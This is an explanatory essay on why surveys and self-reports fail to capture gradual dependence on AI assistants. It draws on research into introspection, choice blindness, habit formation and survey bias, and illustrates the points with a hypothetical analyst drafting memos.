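# Why self-reports miss gradual dependence on AI assistants

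## What does it mean to depend on an AI assistant, and what would reporting it take?

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer requests in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. People use them to write, program, look things up, make decisions and talk about their problems. Some people come to rely on an assistant more over months or years, and researchers want to know how often this happens and to whom.

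Much of the evidence about dependence on AI assistants comes from self-reports. A self-report is anything a person says about their own behaviour, reasons, abilities or feelings, in a survey, a diary or an interview. Asking people is easy, and it works if they know the answer and will give it. Research on introspection, habit and memory gives reason to doubt that they always do, especially when a change has been slow.

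### Use, reliance, habit and dependence

Using an assistant means only operating it, for example to get a limerick about a colleague's birthday. Relying on it means acting on its output or handing it part of a task, as when a cook weighs out flour using the assistant's conversion from cups to grams. Reliance can be well or badly placed. Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, or that the user had reason to check and did not, as when a traveller books a flight without checking the assistant's claim that he needs no visa. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is an act and not a feeling. A programmer who accepts code with a security hole has overrelied on the assistant even if she feels suspicious of it.

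A habit is a behaviour learned by repetition that a familiar situation triggers without a fresh decision. An office worker has a habit if he opens the chatbot whenever an awkward email arrives, before he has read to the end. A person is dependent on an assistant if they work, decide or cope markedly worse without it, or find it hard to stop using it. A shop owner is dependent if she cannot write a letter to a supplier when the service is down. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, as when a translator can no longer write French business letters unaided.

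Overreliance is by definition a case of reliance. Otherwise any of these can occur without the rest:

- The limerick may get a laugh and go no further, which is use without reliance.
- A manager who acts on a summary that a colleague got from the assistant relies on it without using it.
- The traveller may be trying a chatbot for the first time, with no habit, no dependence and no lost skill.
- The office worker may throw away every suggested reply and write his own.
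- Someone who does her tax return with an assistant once a year, checks every figure and never could do it alone is dependent, with no habit and no deskilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper on AI in medicine, uses the term never-skilling for failing to develop an ability because AI displaced the work that would have built it.
- The translator may have changed jobs and no longer need French at all, in which case she has lost a skill and depends on nothing.

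Heavy use of an AI assistant does not by itself show dependence. *Creatures of habit*, a paper on changing clinicians' behaviour, points out that frequent behaviour is not necessarily habitual, and Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) write in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* that heavy use of conversational AI may remain purposeful and controlled.

Researchers do not agree on what "dependence" and "over-reliance" mean. *Brainrot* (2026) defines over-reliance as excessive dependence, which blurs the distinction between the two terms. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses "dependence" for the way a useful tool becomes part of someone's routine, and does not consider that a problem in itself. Survey respondents also have their own ideas of dependence. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026)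 associated AI dependence with constant use, efficiency, delegation and fading ability. A respondent who ticks "dependent" may therefore mean only that she uses AI a lot.

### Practical and emotional dependence

People can depend on an AI assistant practically, for work and decisions, or emotionally, for comfort, company and help with their feelings. One kind of dependence can occur without the other. A programmer who can hardly finish a task without an assistant may feel no attachment to it and readily switch to a rival product. Similarly, a widower may talk to a companion app every evening but do all his paperwork himself.

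With practical tasks there is often an error to point to, such as a flaw in the code or wrong advice that a traveller needs no visa. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that emotional support has no comparable threshold, since nobody can say how much comfort from a machine is too much. They look instead for signs that the reliance has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They call this emotional overreliance, though it is close to dependence in the sense of finding it hard to stop.

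At least one such sign appeared in 63.2% of 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, and observable harm appeared in 10.5%. The donors were volunteers, so the figures are weak evidence about users in general. The signs appeared in only 9.8% of the users' turns, so a user reporting them from memory would have to pick out a few scattered moments from a great deal of ordinary chat.

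### An analyst and her drafts

A hypothetical analyst at a pension fund sends the investment committee a four-page memo every Friday. In January she writes it from the week's figures, which takes her about six hours. Then she pastes it into an AI assistant, asks it to point out mistakes and clumsy sentences, and accepts some of its suggestions. During a bad week in April, she asks for an outline before she starts. The outline is good, so she asks for another the next week. By September she pastes in the figures with two lines of instruction and gets a draft back. The following January the memo takes her two hours, all spent editing.

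She used to decide what the memo would argue, write it herself, and then have the assistant check it. Now the assistant drafts an argument before she has formed her own, and she checks the draft. She no longer practises writing from a blank page, though she may well have become a better editor. She still opens one conversation a week, on the same day, for the same memo, so in either January she could truthfully have said that she used AI once a week to help with her writing.

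Nothing so far shows whether she is dependent. Suppose the service fails one Friday. If the memo takes her three hours and reads as well as usual, she hardly depends on the assistant. If it takes six hours, as it used to, she depends on the assistant for speed but has lost no skill. If it takes two days and the committee complains, she has probably lost skill too. Dependence is the gap between her work with the assistant and her work without it today, while deskilling is how much her unaided work has declined over the past year. She hasn't written a memo unaided for months, so she can only guess at both.

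### Five steps to an accurate report

To report accurately what happened over the year, the analyst would first have to notice that she now begins by asking for a draft. If asking has become a habit, she no longer makes a decision that she could notice. She would also have to remember how long last January's memos took, where she got stuck, and how good they were.

Next she has to compare the two on one scale. Perhaps "writing it myself" meant composing every sentence last year and means approving every sentence now. Then she can give herself the same mark both times in perfectly good faith. (Psychologists call this kind of movement in a person's scale response shift.)

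She must then work out how much of the change is due to the assistant. She might be writing memos faster because she knows the committee better, or because the fund bought better data software. She has to estimate how the year would have gone without the assistant, which she could not observe.

These demands go beyond the usual account of how people answer a survey. *Development and validation of the Cannabis Exposure in Pregnancy Tool (CEPT)* gives one version, taken from the psychologists Schwarz and Oyserman, in which a person understands the question, recalls the behaviour, makes an estimate, fits it to the answer options and edits the answer. These steps cover reporting what one does, but reporting a change also requires a second state to compare with the present one, and a cause.

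Finally, people have to be willing to report their dependence. Social desirability bias, the tendency to answer in ways that other people would view favourably, can distort these reports because some people prefer to hide their AI use. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of 19 computing students, most described concealing their use from classmates and instructors, and some closed tabs or dimmed the screen. Even getting help with emails can embarrass people, and one respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) does not usually tell anyone about it.

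*Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2024) tried to measure the bias by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Since the students are one another's peers, the two figures should roughly match. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, the undergraduates whom the researchers asked to explain the gap mostly cited shame and worries about looking incompetent.

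Shame is a plausible explanation, but the size of the bias remains uncertain. KQED, a public broadcaster, noted that students may be understating their own use, overestimating other people's, or both. If students hide their screens from each other, the 90% figure is itself a guess. The explanations are also self-reports.

Self-reports can also be biased in the opposite direction. Some respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* worked among AI enthusiasts, and one lecturer would not tell such colleagues about a failed AI experiment. If the analyst's employer rewards AI use, she has a reason to exaggerate how much she uses the assistant, and quite possibly another to deny that she needs it.

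### Four kinds of self-report

Most survey questions ask for less than the full five steps. How much less depends on the kind of answer they call for.

| Kind of self-report | Example | Steps it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency estimate | How often did you use an assistant last week? | Noticing, remembering (the past week only), willingness |
| Rating | How dependent on it are you, from 1 to 7? | Noticing, placing oneself on a scale, willingness, and a guess about life without the assistant |
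| Explanation of reasons | Why do you ask it for a first draft? | Noticing, attribution (of the act to a motive or cause), willingness |
| Report of change | Has it changed how you write since last year? | All five |

A frequency estimate can miss the change altogether, as it does with the analyst's one conversation a week, even though it seems the easiest to give. The answer options can also hide a change. In a questionnaire from *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), a study of people repairing database queries, the top option for the past week's use is "more than 6 times a week", so someone who goes from one request a day to fifty would give the same answer.

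The same questionnaire includes the question "Do you think you are dependent on LLMs?", which respondents answer on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They can answer without remembering last year, but they must have an opinion about what would happen if the assistant went away and decide for themselves what "dependent" means.

Explanations carry a different risk because they can be true but incomplete. The analyst may truthfully say that she asks for drafts because it saves time, but leave out that on Fridays she no longer considers any alternative.

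Researchers can spare people the work of remembering how dependent they used to be by asking for the same rating twice and calculating the change themselves. Suh and colleagues followed 114 adults who answered the same five questions about dependence three times over about 14 months. The first two rounds came from an earlier five-week experiment, in which self-reported dependence did not measurably rise, even among participants asked to use an assistant every day. Perhaps five weeks is too short for dependence to grow. But the method assumes that people interpret the questions the same way each time, so ratings could also have stayed flat because people's standards for what counts as dependence shifted along with their behaviour.

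### What "cannot report" can mean

People can probably learn about their dependence on an AI assistant even if they cannot detect it by introspection, because dependence shows in what they do. The analyst could reread her old memos, ask a colleague, or write a memo alone and time it. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, hold that a large part of mental functioning is inaccessible to awareness "no matter how much people introspect". That may well include the mental process that leads the analyst to request a draft when she has a Friday deadline. Wilson and Dunn recommend observing one's own behaviour and looking at oneself through other people's eyes, though they warn of major obstacles to both.

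A weaker reading is that people could know but in practice give inaccurate answers. Hansen, Larsen and Gundersen (2021), in *Reporting on one's behavior*, asked 1,001 Danes during the COVID-19 pandemic how many times they had washed or sanitised their hands the day before. Respondents who first had to say whether the number was above or below 3 reported 10.9 times on average, while those given 30 instead reported 18.1. The hint would not have affected people who remembered and counted. It had less effect when respondents were asked how many people they had been close to, raising the average from 6.7 with a low hint to 8.7 with a high one, so some behaviour is easier to report than other behaviour. Sending a prompt to an assistant is probably more like washing one's hands, and so harder to report accurately.

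People may also know that they depend on an assistant and be unwilling to say so. According to Strack and Schwarz (2007), in *Asking Questions*, survey theory up to the 1980s allowed for hardly any other kind of error. It assumed that respondents had immediate access to the truth about themselves, so a wrong answer had to be a lie. The theory could not easily explain why answers changed when researchers changed only the order of the questions.

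Whether a respondent is unwilling to report something or unaware of it matters because the remedies differ. *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a review of survey research, found that misreporting on embarrassing topics is common but depends largely on the situation, including the survey's design. A more private questionnaire might therefore get a franker answer from the analyst, but it wouldn't help a respondent who doesn't know how many times they washed their hands yesterday. The line between unwilling and unaware is also blurry, since people try to keep unwelcome thoughts from themselves, and Wilson and Dunn conclude that they sometimes succeed for a while.

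What people can report may also depend on which condition is in question. De Souza Santos and colleagues surveyed 119 software practitioners, many of whom easily described how assistants had become part of their routine. The researchers conclude from earlier literature that dependent users are generally aware of their dependence but may underestimate its extent, whereas people who overrely believe that their trust is justified. The claim about overreliance is almost bound to be true, because someone who knew that an answer was wrong would seldom accept it. An engineer might therefore know that she depends on her assistant but greatly misjudge how much, and be unable to name any error it has led her into.

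## How well can people tell why they act as they do?

If someone asked the pension-fund analyst why she now starts her memos from an AI draft, she might say that it saves time or that the outlines are good. People can nearly always give a reason for what they do, and survey researchers routinely ask for one. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people observe the causes of their own behaviour or infer them afterwards, much as an outsider would.

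### Plausible reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people mostly infer the reasons for their own behavior. They proposed that when someone asks us why we did something, we judge which of the things around us would plausibly have had that effect, rather than consult a memory of the mental process behind it. A guest who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may only have asked herself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody she strongly disliked was there.

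Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know many things about themselves that nobody else does, including what they are paying attention to, what they feel and what they plan. But they argue that people cannot observe how one mental state led to another.

In one experiment, researchers posing as consumer surveyors asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. A similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found that people tended to favour those on the right.

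In another experiment, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested whether people know more about their own reasons than an outsider could guess. Women read a long file on an applicant for a crisis counsellor job. The researchers varied five details between readers: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, as an excellent student, as having spilled coffee during her interview, or as having been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then estimated how much each detail had influenced each rating. The researchers could calculate the details' actual effects by comparing the ratings of readers who had received different versions. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their judgment.

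For intelligence, the readers' estimates matched the real effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), but the guessers did just as well, at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations were -0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, so they had practically no idea what had influenced them, and the guessers were about as wrong. The two groups also agreed closely with each other, which suggests that both drew on the same common knowledge. Most people know that good grades make a person seem intelligent, but few suspect that they rate someone more kindly because they are about to meet her.

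### Opinions that change unnoticed

In some of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, people changed their minds without knowing it. In 1973 the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later the students discussed busing in groups of three who agreed with one another. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing came out against it.

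The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check. A comparison group remembered theirs accurately. On average, the students who had favoured busing remembered having opposed it. None of them said the discussion had changed their position, though most said it had made them more aware of the issues or supported what they already thought.

This error is a bigger problem for research on AI assistants than a wrong reason is. Someone who gives a wrong reason knows there is something to explain, but a student who thinks he always opposed busing won't look for whoever changed his mind. The experiment covers only one conversation with a determined classmate, so it can't show how often people forget their earlier opinions in ordinary life.

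### Swapped photographs and swapped answers

Most of this research compared groups of people, so it could seldom prove that any one person's explanation was false. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) used a card trick to do this. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the pairs, he used sleight of hand to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen.

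Participants noticed only 13% of 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they mentioned afterwards were included. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the swapped photograph. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the photograph they had chosen, such as the woman's smile, even though the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. Sounding fluent and sincere is therefore poor evidence that a reason is true. The experiment does not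 show that people also invent their reasons when nobody has tricked them, and Johansson and colleagues mention that reading only as a radical one.

People also miss swaps when the choice matters more than one between strangers' faces. In McLaughlin and Somerville's *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 100 people chose between pensions and detected no more than 37.2% of the swaps. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions with a paper questionnaire that secretly reversed two of each person's answers. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked moments before. Strandberg's *The malleability of political attitudes* (2020) applied the same method to politics. People detect more of the swaps when they hold a strong opinion on the matter, so a user is more likely to miss an assistant's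 misstatement of her view on a question she has barely thought about.

Perhaps many participants notice the swap but say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 64 people, who chose between pictures on a computer while a camera measured their pupils. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, they could point out 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils had widened at swapped pictures whether or not they mentioned the swap. Ten people never mentioned a swap, and nine of them said they had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment.

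The result is weaker for faces, which the original study used, because participants could later identify only 29% of the face swaps they had let pass. Wider pupils may also reflect extra mental effort without awareness, as an earlier team that found the same response concluded. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the 2005 experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants were merely afraid to speak up. Vogel, in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, reports that choice blindness persists even when people are told to look for swaps. However, participants in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable, so trust or politeness probably accounts for some of the silence.

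Researchers have not settled how much of choice blindness is a real failure to notice the switch. But eight of the ten silent participants in the colour-photograph experiment said that they had given reasons for the picture they had not chosen. Even if these participants knew what had happened, their explanations alone would have misled a researcher.

### The case for believing people

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence has weaknesses, some of which they pointed out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. They also conceded that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, a critique from 1981, calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have been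 responding to cues about what the experimenter expected. It also objects to the comparison with outside guessers, because the two groups could give the same answer even if the readers looked inward and the guessers simply guessed well. Other critics objected to the statistics in the job-applicant study, reanalysed it and found evidence that readers had some access to their reasons.

In 2014 the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that researchers often rely on weak tests when they conclude that people are unaware of an influence. They wrote that a good test has to be reliable and sensitive, come soon after the decision, and ask about something the person actually used to decide. They thought the stockings study failed to meet the last requirement. If shoppers inspect the stockings from left to right and switch to each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before, they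 will end up with the last pair. Position then affects only the order of inspection, and a shopper who says she compared the quality is accurately describing how she chose.

That defends the shopper's honesty well, but it doesn't make her answer much more useful to someone who wants to know why the right-hand pair sells. She can report each comparison correctly and still not know that the order decided the outcome. Likewise, the analyst might truthfully say that she kept the assistant's argument because it was sound, without knowing that she would have found a different argument equally sound if she had seen it first.

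Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offered a theory of which reports to trust. At any moment a person attends to a small amount of information, which stays briefly in short-term memory. People can report this information accurately if they say it aloud as they go, or if someone asks for it immediately afterwards. They can't report information that they never attended to. Errors appear when a researcher asks for it anyway and people have to infer an answer.

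By this standard, many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review were bad. Some came too late, some asked people to sum up many occasions at once, and others asked how a person would have reacted if things had been different, which nobody can remember because it didn't happen. In experiments that compare groups, a participant can't remember why she acted differently from people in the other group, because she never made that comparison. And people asked a question such as "why do you suppose you took more electric shock than average?" are likely to answer with a theory rather than a memory.

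Ericsson and Simon found that self-reports matched behavior much better when researchers had asked about specific thoughts at the time. In one set of card-sorting experiments, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, the reasons people gave fitted what they had just done on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But sorting cards by a rule is an unusually clear-cut task, and a stated reason can fit an act without having caused it.

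The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson think people know such things as what they are attending to and what they plan to do. Ericsson and Simon observe that these are the same things their own theory says people can report. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether people are ever aware of the mental process itself.

### Asking how instead of why

Better questions can help people report on their choices more accurately. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph trick with 30 students. After two of the three swaps, the experimenter handed over the photograph and asked for reasons, as in the original study, and participants detected 33% of the swaps. After the other swap, the photograph stayed face down while an interviewer spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the person relive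 the choice, and participants then detected 80% of the swaps.

The interviewer asked what the person saw when the pictures appeared, what they looked at first and what happened next, but she never asked "why". Whenever they began to justify themselves, she brought them back to describing what had happened. The answers differed in content as well as length. People who had only given reasons talked about the faces, while people in the long interview described what they had done, such as going back and forth between the two pictures or imagining saying hello to one of the women.

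The interviewer knew which photographs were false, and this could have affected the result, although the researchers checked the recordings for hints about the faces. Only 8 of the 20 detections came as soon as the person turned the card over, and the rest emerged at the end of the session. Noticing a swap also doesn't show that a person knows why she chose a face, because she only has to remember which one she chose. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that the descriptions of how people chose are reliable too, but they had no independent record of the choosing. They suggest comparing such descriptions with recordings of eye movements.

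### What other people can see

People accept more readily that hidden influences sway others than that they sway themselves. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described several common biases to people, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On the whole, people rated themselves as less prone to these biases than the average American, a pattern the psychologists called the bias blind spot. In another of their studies, participants rated themselves against their peers, then learned that most people rate themselves too highly. Most still insisted that their own ratings were accurate.

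Pronin's explanation is that people judge whether others are biased by what they do, but judge themselves by searching their own thoughts for a biased motive. Bias mostly works without such a motive, so they don't find one. In a later study with Matthew Kugler, people who had first read about the limits of introspection no longer claimed to be less biased than others. An engineer could make the same mistake about AI. He might conclude that a teammate who accepts suggestion after suggestion has stopped thinking, but believe he is still thinking when he accepts as many himself, because he remembers feeling careful.

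The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people know their own thoughts by interpretation, just as they know other people's. According to the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), he thinks people have extra material to interpret in their own case, such as inner speech and mental images. If he is right, whether a person or her friends know her better on a given matter should depend on who has better evidence about it.

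In a 2010 study, the psychologist Simine Vazire had 165 people rate their own personalities, collected ratings of them from friends and strangers, and compared all the ratings with how the people did on tests of behaviour. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, which are hard to see from outside. Friends were better judges of intelligence and creativity, the traits people have most reason to flatter themselves about. For talkativeness and other outgoing behaviour, all three groups were about equally accurate. In an earlier study, Vazire and Matthias Mehl recorded snippets of participants' daily lives over four days and found that people close to the participants predicted their everyday behaviour as accurately as the participants did.

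These studies did not involve AI, but they suggest that users and the people around them are good judges of different things. The analyst probably knows best how uneasy she gets when the service is down, while the investment committee may be better placed to judge whether her arguments have become weaker. But observers of a dependent user also miss things. The committee, for example, sees her memos but not her prompts.

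### "Has the assistant changed how you decide?"

Answering a survey question like this one requires all five steps of an accurate report. The respondent has to sum up many decisions, most of them long past, and she can easily miss a change, as Goethals and Reckman's students did after a single discussion. Part of the change may also be that she has stopped doing something. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook such non-events, and the analyst may well overlook that she no longer sketches an argument before opening the assistant.

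People will answer anyway, probably from their general beliefs about AI. A respondent who has read that chatbots make people lazy may say yes, and one who thinks of the assistant as a kind of calculator may say no, even if their decisions have changed equally. Researchers could check for this with the comparison used in the job-applicant study, by describing a typical user to people who have never used an assistant and asking them to predict her answer. If the predictions matched users' answers, those answers would add little to what anyone could have guessed.

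Narrower questions stand a better chance if they come within a minute or so of the decision and concern things the person was attending to:

- Did you have an answer in mind before you asked the assistant, and what was it?
- Which parts of its reply did you read before you accepted it?
- Did you consider any option that it had not mentioned?
- What were you thinking about when you accepted?

An even safer method would be to have the analyst write down which way she is leaning before she opens the assistant. If she writes "keep the bonds" at ten o'clock and recommends selling them at eleven, there is a record of the change and she doesn't have to rely on memory. She may still be wrong about what caused it, since new figures could have arrived in between. To find the cause, researchers would have to choose at random which Fridays she uses the assistant, then compare those Fridays with the others.

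Asking people about their thinking can also change it. Ericsson and Simon found that putting thoughts into words affects thinking when it makes people attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. An analyst who has stopped forming a leaning may start again if she has to write one down every Friday. That would be good for her memos, but it would hide how she works when nobody asks.

As a task becomes routine, people may be able to report less about how they do it, even when they are asked at the right time. In a 1966 experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people learned pairs of words more easily with the help of a linking word from an earlier list, and most could say that they had used one. A group that practised the pairs for ten more rounds reported using the link significantly less often. Ericsson and Simon argue that with practice people recalled the answer directly, so there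 was no intermediate step to report.

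## Why does a habit of asking the AI go unnoticed?

Habit can remove the decision to act, which is a bigger step than the intermediate ones that practice can remove from a task. If an office worker asks the AI for help with awkward emails out of habit, without deciding to, he won't have weighed any options that he could report.

### Cue, response and reward

Most habits begin as deliberate actions. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) describes how this changes. When someone repeats a rewarding action in the same setting, she gradually associates it with whatever regularly precedes it, such as a place, a time of day or the previous action in a sequence. Eventually this cue brings the action to mind whether or not she is thinking of her original purpose. Drivers, for example, reach for the seatbelt without picturing a crash each time. People can still override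 a habit if they have a reason and an opportunity to do so.

One way to test for a habit is to make the reward less appealing and see whether the behaviour continues. Rats that have pressed a lever for food often enough keep pressing it when they no longer want the food. *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data* (Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat it there even when it was stale. They ate less of it in a meeting room, or when they had to use the hand they didn't normally eat with.

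Other attempts to show this in people have gone less well. *Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications* reports no robust sign of habit on this kind of test, even after people trained for a long time with phone apps, though the researchers suspect the test is partly to blame. Psychologists also dispute whether habits run without goals. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a reply to Wood, Mazar and Neal, argues that they dismissed goal-based explanations too easily. If the critics are right, an analyst who says she opens the assistant to save time may be closer to the truth than habit theory suggests, even if she didn't think about time when she opened it.

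People tend to think about something else while they act out of habit. In *Habits in everyday life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) had participants report every hour on what they were experiencing. Participants were likely to be thinking about something unrelated when doing things they did almost daily in the same setting, while their thoughts tended to match what they were doing during less familiar activities. Ericsson and Simon held that people can't report what they never attended to, so people have little to report about a habitual act.

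Habits also mostly lead people to do what they want. Rebar and colleagues (2025) sampled people's behaviour six times a day for a week and found that habit had started 65% of it and that 76% matched the person's intentions. At least 41% was therefore both started by habit and intended. People have little reason to notice a habit that does what they would have chosen anyway, but they do notice when it misfires. Wood, Mazar and Neal retell the example of a professor who walks up to his usual entrance although he knows it is closed for building work.

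### A curve with no first day

In *How are habits formed*, Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010) tracked habits as they formed in 96 volunteers, nearly all of them postgraduate students. Each volunteer chose something healthy that they didn't already do, such as drinking a bottle of water with lunch, and was asked to do it every day for 84 days in response to the same daily event. They were also asked to rate online each day how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I do without thinking". The researchers added up seven of these ratings to get a score from 0 to 42 for automaticity, meaning how far the behaviour runs without thought or effort.

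For each person the researchers then fitted a curve:

y = a − b·e^(−cx)

Here y is the automaticity score on day x, a is the plateau that the score approaches, b is the gap between the starting score and the plateau, and c determines how fast the gap closes. The gap shrinks by the same fraction each day, so early repetitions add more than later ones.

Of the 82 people who supplied enough data, 39 had scores that fitted the curve well. They took a median of 66 days to reach 95% of their plateau, and the range was 18 to 254 days. The study lasted 84 days, so the longer times are extrapolations. Missing a single day lowered scores by only about 0.3 points. Many of the other 43 people had repeated the behaviour less consistently, and eight showed no rise.

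Someone with the median value of each constant would start at 5 points and reach 13 after a week, 26 after a month and 33 after 66 days. Even on the first day, when the score climbs fastest, it would rise by only about 1.2 points, roughly the same as one of the seven answers moving up by one notch. No single day marks the start of the habit, and the 95% mark is only a convention, which the researchers needed because the curve never quite reaches its plateau. Wood, Mazar and Neal likewise see no dividing line between a weak habit and a strong one.

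The study had only 39 participants, and the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. In *The Shape of Habits*, De Wit, Bieleke and colleagues planned to repeat the study with 800 participants in four countries and to test an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. A habit that formed this way would be even harder to notice early, because the first repetitions would barely strengthen it.

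In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023), Buyalskaya and her colleagues studied habits without questionnaires, using over 12 million observations of gym attendance and over 40 million of handwashing in hospitals. They trained a separate model for each person to predict the behaviour from its context, such as the day of the week or the time since the last visit. They counted a habit as formed when the predictability of the person's behaviour had largely levelled off. According to Caltech's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits*, gym habits took an average of about six months to form, and handwashing habits took a few weeks.

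This method doesn't rely on self-knowledge, but predictable behaviour isn't necessarily automatic. A man who meets a friend at the gym every Tuesday is predictable even if he has to talk himself into going each time. Some of the hospital staff may also have had the handwashing habit before the records began. Still, both methods show a gradual rise that takes weeks to many months, depending on the person and the behaviour.

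Lally's volunteers had chosen their habit and answered questions about it for weeks, but people who drift into a habit get no such prompting. They may also fail to predict it. Acland and Levy, in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, paid people to go to the gym and asked them to predict how often they would go once the payments stopped. Attendance stayed higher afterwards, which the researchers interpret as habit formation, and participants appear not to have predicted this. An unplanned habit may be weaker, however. *Time to Form a Habit*, a review of research on health habits, reports that people form stronger habits when they choose the behaviour themselves.

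### Why people say they drink coffee

People can fail to notice that even a well-established habit is causing their behaviour. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (Mazar and Wood, 2022) compared what drives people's behaviour with what they think drives it.

One of their two studies followed 112 American college students who drank coffee. When the researchers first asked what made them drink it, the students said that tiredness mattered about twice as much as habit, according to Miller in *Wake up and smell the habit*, a press release from the University of Southern California. For the next week, the students recorded their coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours. Habit predicted their coffee drinking as strongly as tiredness did.

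The students were right that tiredness played a part, but they ranked it too far above habit. A student who always has coffee at eight is probably also sleepy then. She can feel the sleepiness, but the pull of the routine has no distinct feeling for her to notice.

A week of records can't prove that habit caused the drinking, since students with strong coffee habits might also like coffee more. The other study, an online experiment with 809 adults, dealt with this by creating a habit. Participants first recalled a positive, negative or neutral memory, then repeatedly pressed a left-hand or a right-hand key. Finally, the researchers asked whether they would help by doing extra trials, and participants answered by pressing one of the same keys.

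People who had mainly practised the key that now meant "no" were more likely to refuse to help a stranger than people who had practised both keys equally. Participants tended to put their answer down to their mood, but it depended far more on a key-pressing habit that they had formed in one sitting and that had nothing to do with generosity.

To test whether participants simply hadn't thought hard about their reasons, Mazar and Wood rewarded them for accurate explanations. Participants still attributed habitual behavior to their inner states, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. This suggests that a dependent user who gives the wrong reason for asking the AI isn't necessarily hiding the real one.

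Participants made the same mistake when they explained other people's behaviour. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain themselves with the theories they would apply to anyone. It differs from the bias blind spot, where people readily see in others the biases they miss in themselves. If the pension-fund analyst asked a colleague why she starts from an AI draft, he might therefore give the same answer she would, that it saves time. She would learn more by asking him what he has seen her do.

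Wood and Mazar, writing for CNN (2022), suggest that habit "just doesn't feel like a good explanation". Saying that you did something because you usually do it doesn't seem to answer the question. Surveys that ask for people's "reasons" or "motives" for using AI probably make them even less likely to mention habit, because a habit is not a reason or a motive.

The experiments show that people can badly underrate habit, but not how much habit contributes to any particular use of an assistant. A key press practised in a single session is very different from a working routine that has grown over months, and most coffee drinkers aren't working to a deadline, as someone using an assistant may be.

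### Can people rate their own habits?

Psychologists mostly measure habit by asking people about it, which seems odd if people overlook habit as a cause. The most common tool is the Self-Report Habit Index, the same 12 statements that Lally's volunteers rated, each on a seven-point scale. Another measure multiplies how often people say they do something by how regularly they say a given cue is present when they do it. When the psychologist Benjamin Gardner reviewed 136 studies of health habits, 88% had used the index and 12% the other measure.

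Critics object that people can't answer the questions, because lack of awareness is one mark of a habit. The stronger the habit, the less a person should know about it. To agree with "I start doing it before I realize I'm doing it", a person has to remember moments that she didn't notice at the time.

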